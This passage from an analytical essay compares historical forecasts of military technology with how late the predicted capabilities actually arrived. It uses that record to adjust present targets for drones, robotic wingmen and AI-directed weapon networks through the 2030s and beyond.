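| Machine with an IQ score above 150 | 1990 | Language models, from 2023 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Weather manipulation in war | By 2000 | American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail from 1967; a 1977 treaty banned such methods | 0.1 | At least 1.7 |
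| Direct link between brain and computer to extend intelligence | 2010 | Implants have let paralysed people move a cursor since 2004 | 0.9 | At least 1.3 |

Five of the ten predicted developments arrived by the forecast date if the forecasts are read generously, and none did if they are read strictly. A good panel that gives median dates should see half of its predictions come true by those dates.

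The experts were also overconfident. Gordon and Helmer asked three of the panels, but not the weapons panel, for the year by which they were 90 percent confident that each event would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds year, so only about one event in ten should have a timing ratio above 1.8. In the table, three events do on the generous reading and eight on the strict one. The weapons panel thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half of its systems. DARPA's billion dollars did not halve the wait for expert systems, and Reagan's missile-defence programme did not halve it for lasers in orbit.

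A later Delphi exercise was more accurate. In 1981, experts considered 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. According to Kott and Perconti, 13 of the 18 predictions (72 percent) proved right after 30 years. Tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in 20. The questions were simpler than RAND's because the experts only had to say yes or no for a single date.

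### Why 14 percent and 76 percent can both be right

Fye and colleagues scored forecasts across many kinds of technology in 2013. As Kott and Perconti summarise it, 38 to 39 percent of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those for 11 years or more did. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2010 for 2020, the margin is:

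0.30 × 10 years = 3 years

so the event had to happen between 2017 and 2023. A 20-year forecast has a margin of six years each way. In terms of timing ratios, success means a figure between 0.7 and 1.3.

This test is hard to pass. The average weapons programme in Marshall and Meckling's study, with a ratio of 1.5, would fail it. The Predator trial, with a ratio of 0.6, would also fail, because the drone was ready too soon. Only two of the ten forecasts in the RAND table above pass, even on the generous reading.

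Kott and Perconti set a deadline instead, so a machine that arrived 20 years early counted in full. The two rules can give very different scores. Suppose someone in 1990 forecast ten machines for 2010. Seven arrived between 1992 and 2002, one in 2008 and one in 2021, and the last never did. With a deadline of 2010, the forecaster scores 8 out of 10. With a margin of 30 percent of the 20-year forecast, the score is 1 out of 10, because only the 2008 machine arrived between 2004 and 2016.

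The two studies also covered different forecasts, so their figures don't contradict each other. Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, while nearly all of Kott and Perconti's looked 20 to 29 years ahead. A laboratory choosing what to study mostly needs to know whether something will exist, so a figure near 0.76, lowered somewhat to allow for the easy statements, is more relevant. An army deciding when to retire its tanks also needs the date, and the record on dates is much closer to 14 percent.

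Even dates can look predictable when forecasters assess their own forecasts. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, predicts when a technology will reach 30 percent of its potential users in industrial countries. Its founder, William Halal, reported in 2013 that for forecasts ten years ahead the average error was between one year early and three years late. Errors of that size would nearly all pass Fye's test, but most forecasts that far ahead in Fye's own sample failed.

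## What the record implies for present forecasts of military AI

The table lists the main dated forecasts from all six jobs. Horizons are in years, and the next three columns give the timing ratio at each stage of arrival. Waits that have not ended are counted up to 2026. A dash marks a stage that the forecast did not cover or that has no clear date.

| Forecast | Horizon | Worked in a test | Regular service | Wide use in war | Kind of change |
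|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All jobs together** | | | | | |
| RAND panel: automated ground warfare (1964) | 20 | — | — | 1.4 in part, 2.9 more fully | Helped people who kept the job |
| Office of Net Assessment: a military revolution (1995) | 20 to 50 | — | — | 1.4 and 0.5 | New ways of fighting, no quick victories |
| **Air defence** | | | | | |
| SAGE prototype (1953) | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 2.5 | Never used | Helped people who kept the job |
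| Eastport missile defence (1985) | 15 to 25 | — | At least 2.7 and 1.6 | — | Changed little |
| **Finding the enemy** | | | | | |
| JASON barrier, Laos half (1966) | 1 | — | 1.2 | 2.2 | Helped people who kept the job |
| Westmoreland: constant surveillance (1969) | 10 | Before the speech | — | 2.2 in part, 5.3 more fully | Replaced many patrols, with drone crews in their place |
| **Hitting targets** | | | | | |
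| Westmoreland: near-certain first-round kills (1969) | 10 | — | — | At least 5.7 | Came close in good conditions |
| Assault Breaker (1978) | 3 | 1.3 | Never as a system | Never as a system | Mattered in a different job |
| **Advising pilots and commanders** | | | | | |
| Speech recognition (1983) | 5 to 9 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 3.7 in cockpits | — | Helped in minor ways |
| Naval battle management (1983) | 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 for ships' readiness | 4.1 for proposing targets | Helped, with smaller staffs |
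| Understanding streams of text (1983) | 10 | 4 | — | 4.3 | Helped people who kept the job |
| Pilot's Associate (1988) | 3 | Same year | At least 12.7 | At least 12.7 | Changed little |
| **Moving without crews** | | | | | |
| Remotely piloted strike aircraft (1971) | 9 to 18 | Same year | — | 1.7 to 3.3 | Replaced some pilots |
| Aquila (1979) | 4 | Failed | Never | Never | Changed little |
| Self-driving ground scout (1983) | 2 to 9 | 1.0 to 2.2 | At least 4.8 | At least 4.8 | Changed little |
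| Robots among the Army's armoured vehicles (1985) | 6 | — | — | 6.7 steered remotely, in Ukraine | Replaced some drivers and porters |
| Predator trial (1994) | 2.5 | 0.6 | — | About 3 | Replaced pilots aboard |
| Congress: a third of deep-strike aircraft (2000) | 10 | 0.4 | At least 2.6 | — | Changed little |
| Congress: a third of ground combat vehicles (2000) | 15 | — | At least 1.7 | — | Mattered in different jobs |
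| **Linking the force** | | | | | |
| Owens: "system of systems" (1995) | 15 | — | At least 2.1 | — | Helped, in parts |
| *Joint Vision 2010*: massed effects without massed forces (1996) | 14 | — | — | 0.5 for an invasion, at least 2.1 for a whole war | Smaller invasion force, larger occupation |
| Future Combat Systems (2003) | 7 | — | At least 3.3 | — | Changed little |

Twelve of the 22 forecasts have an entry for tests, and in nine of those the machine had already passed a test or did so within 1.5 times the forecast horizon. Wide use in war took much longer. Only the Office of Net Assessment's forecast and *Joint Vision 2010* came true early on any reading, and both described war in general rather than a particular kind of machine. The kinds of machine that did come into wide use took about 1.7 to 7 times as long as forecast.

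How long the technology took to arrive, if it arrived at all, depended on the job. Air-defence computers entered service quickly, but a shield against a large nuclear attack still does not exist. Sensors, guided weapons and networks worked best against weak enemies. Decision aids arrived early for narrow clerical work but took about four times as long as forecast for broad work. Uncrewed aircraft came long before uncrewed ground vehicles. No row of the table shows machines simply replacing people as forecast. Patrols, pilots and supply drivers come closest, but armies moved many of the people affected into other jobs.

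The table's 22 rows are a small sample, and they aren't all independent, because they come from 17 documents or programmes. DARPA's 1983 plan supplied four of them, so a single missing idea could delay several at once. The sample also leans towards famous American forecasts, and the Pilot's Associate has the worst figure partly because its forecast horizon was short. So the table can show roughly how late predicted capabilities tend to arrive, but it can't support a precise probability.

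### Targets for buying drones

Most present forecasts with dates are programme targets, and one has already come due. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, which was to offset China's larger forces with cheap uncrewed machines. She promised "attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands" (attritable means cheap enough to lose) within 18 to 24 months, as Greenwalt quoted to Congress in *DOD's Replicator Program* (2023). A year before the deadline she said the programme was "on track", according to Air University. When the deadline came in August 2025 the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The Washington Times (2025) reported that supporters thought Replicator's more important job was to change how the Pentagon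 buys things. They may be right, but the target Hicks announced was thousands of systems.

Thousands of systems did arrive in 2026 through other programmes. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 uncrewed vessels sent to the Middle East command by early November. If those count, Replicator's promise took about 38 months to meet instead of 24. That is 1.6 times as long as planned, almost exactly the average that Marshall and Meckling found for ordinary weapons in 1962. If only Replicator's own systems count, the promise may still be unmet.

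Daniel Driscoll, then the U.S. Army's civilian head, said in November 2025 that the Army aimed to buy at least a million drones in two to three years, in an interview carried by The Jerusalem Post. That would require 330,000 to 500,000 a year, about seven to ten times the roughly 50,000 it was then buying. TWZ's *Army Sets Out To Buy A Million Drones By 2028* reports that senior Army officials admitted the service was behind other countries, particularly in armed drones for small units.

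Drone Dominance, a separate Pentagon programme, aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027 through a series of contests in which soldiers fly the competing models. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports orders for about 30,000 after the first contest and plans for about 60,000 after the second, in late summer 2026, which together make up about 45 percent of the goal. Two more main contests are to follow at intervals of about six months, so the last would fall in autumn 2027 at the earliest, and many of the drones ordered after it would probably arrive in 2028. Edwards (2026), in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*, reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon had accepted its first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more units to the services.

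In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later. If he meant the calendar year, he is very likely wrong, since Drone Dominance had ordered or planned only about 90,000. If he meant the fiscal year, he has until the end of September 2027. He was also asking for roughly $50 billion on top of the $53.6 billion in the 2027 budget request (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

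### Guesses about the force of the 2030s

Best guesses are rarer. In July 2024, Mark Milley, who had recently retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, guessed that "25% to a third of the U.S. military will be robotic" in ten to fifteen years (quoted in Ceder 2024).

David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October 2026 that by 2030 there would be "the beginning of autonomous systems of autonomous systems", along with AI staff officers that never sleep. In TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026), he describes sensors that report to a central command system, which then directs weapons with little or no human involvement. Westmoreland described almost the same thing in 1969, and Owens used nearly the same phrase as Petraeus in 1995. The similarity doesn't make Petraeus wrong, and he has the advantage of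 seeing most of the parts at work in Ukraine.

O'Hanlon's sceptical forecasts of 2000 held up fairly well, and in 2018 he made a new set for the years to 2040 in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*. He kept his 29 technologies and added ten, including AI, offensive cyber operations and battery-powered engines. He thought change might be faster and more consequential than in the previous 20 years, with progress in robotics and computing probably extending into AI. This forecast deserves some extra attention because his earlier ones were sceptical. Six years into the period, small drones alone make it look like a good forecast.

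RAND researchers have avoided dates and asked what kind of change AI might bring. One 2026 report examines four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. ScienceBlog singles out the finding on quantity, which rests on a mathematical model from the time of the First World War. In the best-known model of that period, Frederick Lanchester's, a force's strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number:

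strength = quality × number²

By that rule, 950 drones would narrowly beat 300 that were each ten times as effective, since 950² is 902,500 and 10 × 300² is 900,000. The rule assumes that every drone can attack any enemy at any time, which jamming or distance often prevents. Still, it gives a reason to expect large numbers of cheap drones to matter. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think such drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. American planners hoped the same of precision weapons in the 1970s.

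### Worked case: 500 robotic wingmen by 2032

In September 2026 Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that the service intended to field at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, by 2032. He added that they would be "performing many of the same missions that we do with manned fighters". DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) reports that two companies have begun producing them. Meink predicted both how many aircraft the Air Force would field and what they would do, and these predictions need different reference classes, or sets of similar past cases.

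For the number, the closest class is ordinary weapons programmes. Prototypes have flown, the companies have production lines, and nobody needs a new idea to build the airframe. Marshall and Meckling's ratios for such programmes averaged 1.5 and reached 2.5, and the horizon here is six years:

2026 + 1.5 × 6 = 2035

2026 + 2.5 × 6 = 2041

The record for uncrewed aircraft varies more widely. Applying Predator's figure of 0.6 would give a date of 2030, but Aquila never entered service, and Congress's target for uncrewed deep-strike aircraft is still unmet 16 years after its deadline.

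The Air Force asked for $996.5 million in 2027 to start buying the aircraft. At its early estimate of about $30 million each, that would pay for about 33. Officials say the real price is lower, and at $20 million it would pay for about 50. To have 500 in service by 2032, the Air Force must order an average of 100 a year over about five budgets. The next few requests would have to be two to four times as large, or the price would have to fall a great deal. The best single estimate for reaching 500 looks like about 2035, with perhaps one chance in five of reaching it by 2032 and about the same chance that the Air Force never buys that many.

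Past forecasts that an uncrewed machine would take over crewed missions are the better comparison for the job itself. Remotely piloted strike aircraft took 1.7 to 3.3 times as long as their supporters expected, and the same ratio would give 2036 to 2046 for the current forecast. The record also suggests that drones are more likely to help crewed aircraft than to replace them. They would carry extra missiles, fly ahead with sensors or draw fire, while a person in a nearby cockpit decided what they should do. The Air Force's term "wingman" describes this role, so its own concept is more modest than Meink's sentence.

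Another target from the same budget season is easier to believe. Meink expects 100 new drones to replace the Reaper by 2029 and 500 by 2032. The Reaper already has no crew, so the Air Force doesn't have to change how it fights.

### Worked case: a third of the force by 2039

Milley's guess was for ten to fifteen years out, and he didn't say what the share was a share of. On the loosest reading, each robot counts as one unit. O'Hanlon noted in 2018 that the Pentagon already had some 20,000 unmanned vehicles, and 200,000 small drones would easily outnumber all of America's crewed aircraft and armoured vehicles. By that count, Milley would be right by about 2028, years early, but it would mean very little. On the strictest reading, machines would do the work of a third of the people in uniform, and no military has come near that.

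Congress's 2000 measure, the share of combat aircraft and combat vehicles that have no crew, lies between the two. The reference class is forecasts that machines would take over much of a whole force's work: those of the RAND panel, Westmoreland's on surveillance, those about remotely piloted strike aircraft and the Army's robots of 1985, and Congress's two targets. Their ratios run from 1.4 to 6.7, with a median of about 2.6. The table applies some of these ratios to Milley's horizons, counting from 2024.

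| Ratio | If he meant 10 years | If he meant 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (on time) | 2034 | 2039 |
| 1.7 | 2041 | 2050 |
| 2.6 | 2050 | 2063 |
| 5.3 | 2077 | 2104 |

The 2104 date is a poor basis for planning, because multiplying assumes that delay grows in proportion to the horizon, which is probably untrue for long horizons. Adding years is a useful check. The forecasts in this class that came true were between 7 and 43 years late, with a median of around 20, which would move Milley's range to the 2050s. The two methods roughly agree.

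There is also a reason that has nothing to do with old forecasts. Suppose a tank or fighter stays in service for 40 years. The military then replaces about 2.5 percent of its fleet each year, and replacing a third takes:

33 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 13 years

To reach a third by 2037, the Pentagon would have had to stop buying crewed aircraft and vehicles in 2024, the year Milley spoke, and it did not. The drone programmes instead add robots without retiring anything. The United States will therefore probably own many more machines, which people will have to launch, maintain and supervise. The Congressional Research Service asks how many troops Replicator's thousands of uncrewed systems would take away from other work.

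### The case for a break with the past

Six forecasts in the first table describe capabilities that came into wide use between 2022 and 2026: the RAND panel's, the Office of Net Assessment's, Westmoreland's on surveillance, DARPA's on naval targeting and on text, and the Army's on ground robots. The forecasts date from 1964 to 1995, so their ratios differ enormously. The likeliest explanation for the capabilities arriving together is that cheap cameras, light batteries, satellite internet and neural networks all matured within about 15 years, and then a large war gave armies a reason to use them. The technologies that forecasters in 1969 had to wait for are available in 2026, so the old ratios may greatly overstate future delays. But the war in Ukraine accounts for most of the six, so this evidence rests largely on one conflict.

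AI now improves far faster than it did in the 1980s, and the improvements are more useful. Expert systems needed new rules for each task, but improving a current model often makes it better at reading reports, recognising vehicles and writing code all at once. An army can also install a better model without building a new vehicle.

Sceptics have fewer grounds in physics for doubting forecasts than they used to. In an interview with ChinaTalk's *War in Taiwan*, O'Hanlon recalls that enthusiasts in the 1990s expected vehicles to drive at 125 miles an hour over rough ground by 2010. His physics degree was enough to make him doubt it. None of the present targets requires a machine to strain physical limits in that way.

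Ukraine shows how fast a country at war can adopt new equipment. RUSI's *The Future of War* attributes nearly 90 percent of Russia's front-line casualties to unmanned systems and puts Ukraine's output at about eight million drones a year, which would be four times the figure Ukraine gave for 2024. RUSI describes weekly software updates, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, describes six-week cycles. Either is extremely fast by Pentagon standards.

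War has also led the United States to field systems faster. Replicator fielded hundreds of systems in two years of peacetime effort. In about ten months of 2026, spurred by the war against Iran, the Pentagon sent Central Command more than 25,000. The comparison makes the later effort look better than it was, because more than 24,000 of these were counter-drone systems, a category that can include small and simple equipment, and the count is the Pentagon's own. Even so, the change of pace is hard to dismiss.

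Testing has sped up as well. In the first Drone Dominance contest, only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, a few months later, all 11 models that flew the long-distance trial reached 15 kilometres. The true gain may be smaller, because weaker companies may have stayed out of that trial. Still, DARPA's land vehicle needed a year or more for each comparable step.

### The case that the old delays will return

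Replicator is the best evidence on this side because it failed recently and had modern technology. Its known purchases included the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition already on sale, so it did not depend on a breakthrough in AI. Two months after the announcement, Greenwalt told Congress that the acquisition system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines", except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budgeting rules. He was right, and his forecast is one of the more precise sceptical ones in this history. A lack of money may explain part of the shortfall. The Pentagon sought $300 million for Replicator from other accounts, received $200 million more for 2024 and asked for $500 million for 2025. If Congress grants the 2027 request for drones and counter-drone work, that funding will be about 100 times the 2025 request.

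Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed American and Ukrainian specialists about what slows military AI. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), he finds that most present uses are narrow aids for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that drones still need a good deal of attention from their pilots. He blames entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base. He thinks a total war with an equal opponent would remove most of these barriers, but the United States would still lack substitutes for Chinese drone parts and would have to rework doctrine, training and supply, possibly after the fighting had begun. He also wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing rather than gut it, because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust. The record supports him on testing. Operational tests of the Aquila showed the Army in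 time that it was buying a bad aircraft, while Patriot crews found some faults only in war.

The US Army's summer of 2026 looked much like the old pattern. In April and May, about 3,500 American soldiers trained in Germany against a force that included Ukrainian drone operators, and the Ukrainians did much better. In August, reports emerged that the Army would end the drone mission of an airborne battalion it had assigned to learn from Ukraine less than a year before. Driscoll resigned the same month. *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership* (2026) describes a bipartisan letter from three senators and a congressman protesting the decision to end the mission. Horowitz warns against reading too much into this. The acting chief of staff has been undoing much of his predecessor's work, and Drone Dominance is Hegseth's program, not the Army's. But a million-drone goal that one official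 announced is at greater risk once he leaves. DARPA, for example, cancelled its land vehicle within days of Clinton Kelly's departure.

Countermeasures are growing along with the weapons. About 18 of every 19 systems the Pentagon sent to Central Command were meant to stop drones. Any forecast that assumes attack drones will be as effective in the 2030s as they are today repeats the mistake made in the Sidewinder trials, of assuming that targets in combat would behave as they had on the range.

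The evidence on what kind of change AI brings is the least favourable to optimists. Steckler credits AI with greatly increasing the speed and scale of American air strikes on Iran, but says the strikes brought no strategic success and AI did not change how America fights. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, goes further and counts the campaign as another failure of strategic air power. Milley expects the country that adopts AI fastest to gain the most decisive advantage. Cebrowski and Garstka said much the same about networks, but that advantage lasted only until the other side had a network too.

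### Adjusting the dates

The answer to this dispute depends on what caused the old delays. Sorting the late entries in the first table by main cause is a matter of judgement, but missing technology explains about seven of them, including the Pilot's Associate, the ground scout and machines that understand text. Money, requirements or quarrels between services explain about five, including Assault Breaker and Owens's network. If AI has removed most of the technical obstacles but few of the others, about half of the old delay should recur.

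The Cold War record won't apply equally to all military AI. Small drones and software need no new fleet and can improve every few weeks, so a ratio of 1 to 1.5 seems right for them. Large aircraft and vehicles still depend on yearly budgets and factories, so 1.5 to 2.5 is a safer range. Anything that requires an army to reorganise itself or give up a decision belongs with the slower cases. O'Hanlon similarly concluded from his own errors that technology is partly foreseeable, but what military organisations do with it is much less so. He adds that a rival can make these organisations act. The Air Force was slow to arm its drones until the CIA did so. The Pentagon is now setting up a separate command for autonomous warfare, which may become such a rival.

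Petraeus himself told an audience at the House of Lords in September that American defence institutions were not changing fast enough to exploit the technology, UK Defence Journal reported. His forecast for 2030 is cautiously worded, since "the beginning" could mean a successful test, and tests usually came on time. Applying ratios of 2 to 4 to his four-year horizon would put a force that routinely fights this way between 2034 and 2042.

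The adjusted dates below assume no war between the United States and China. Such a war would probably bring the purchases forward and could make several of the other dates irrelevant.

| Forecast | Date given | Adjusted date | Kind of change the record makes likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator: thousands of systems (2023) | August 2025 | Late 2026, counting other programmes | More machines, with people directing them |
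| Drone Dominance: 200,000 drones (2025) | 2027 | 2028 | Helps infantry, who keep the job |
| Army: a million drones (2025) | Late 2027 to late 2028 | Late 2028 to 2030, if the goal survives Driscoll | Helps infantry and moves some into drone crews |
| Air Force: 500 robotic wingmen (2026) | 2032 | About 2035 | Helps fighter pilots, and takes over some missions later |
| Air Force: 500 successors to the Reaper (2026) | 2032 | About 2035 | Replaces one uncrewed aircraft with another |
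| Petraeus: AI staff officers (2026) | 2030 | On time as assistants | Smaller staffs, with officers approving the plans |
| Petraeus: networks that direct weapons by themselves (2026) | 2030, as a beginning | 2030 in tests, 2034 to 2042 in wide use | Earliest in air defence, where automatic firing is already normal |
| Milley: up to a third robotic (2024) | 2034 to 2039 | By 2028 counting every drone; the 2050s for combat aircraft and vehicles | Robots added to the force more than people removed |
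| O'Hanlon: faster change than in 2000–2020 (2018) | 2040 | On course | New ways of fighting; organisations decide how much |
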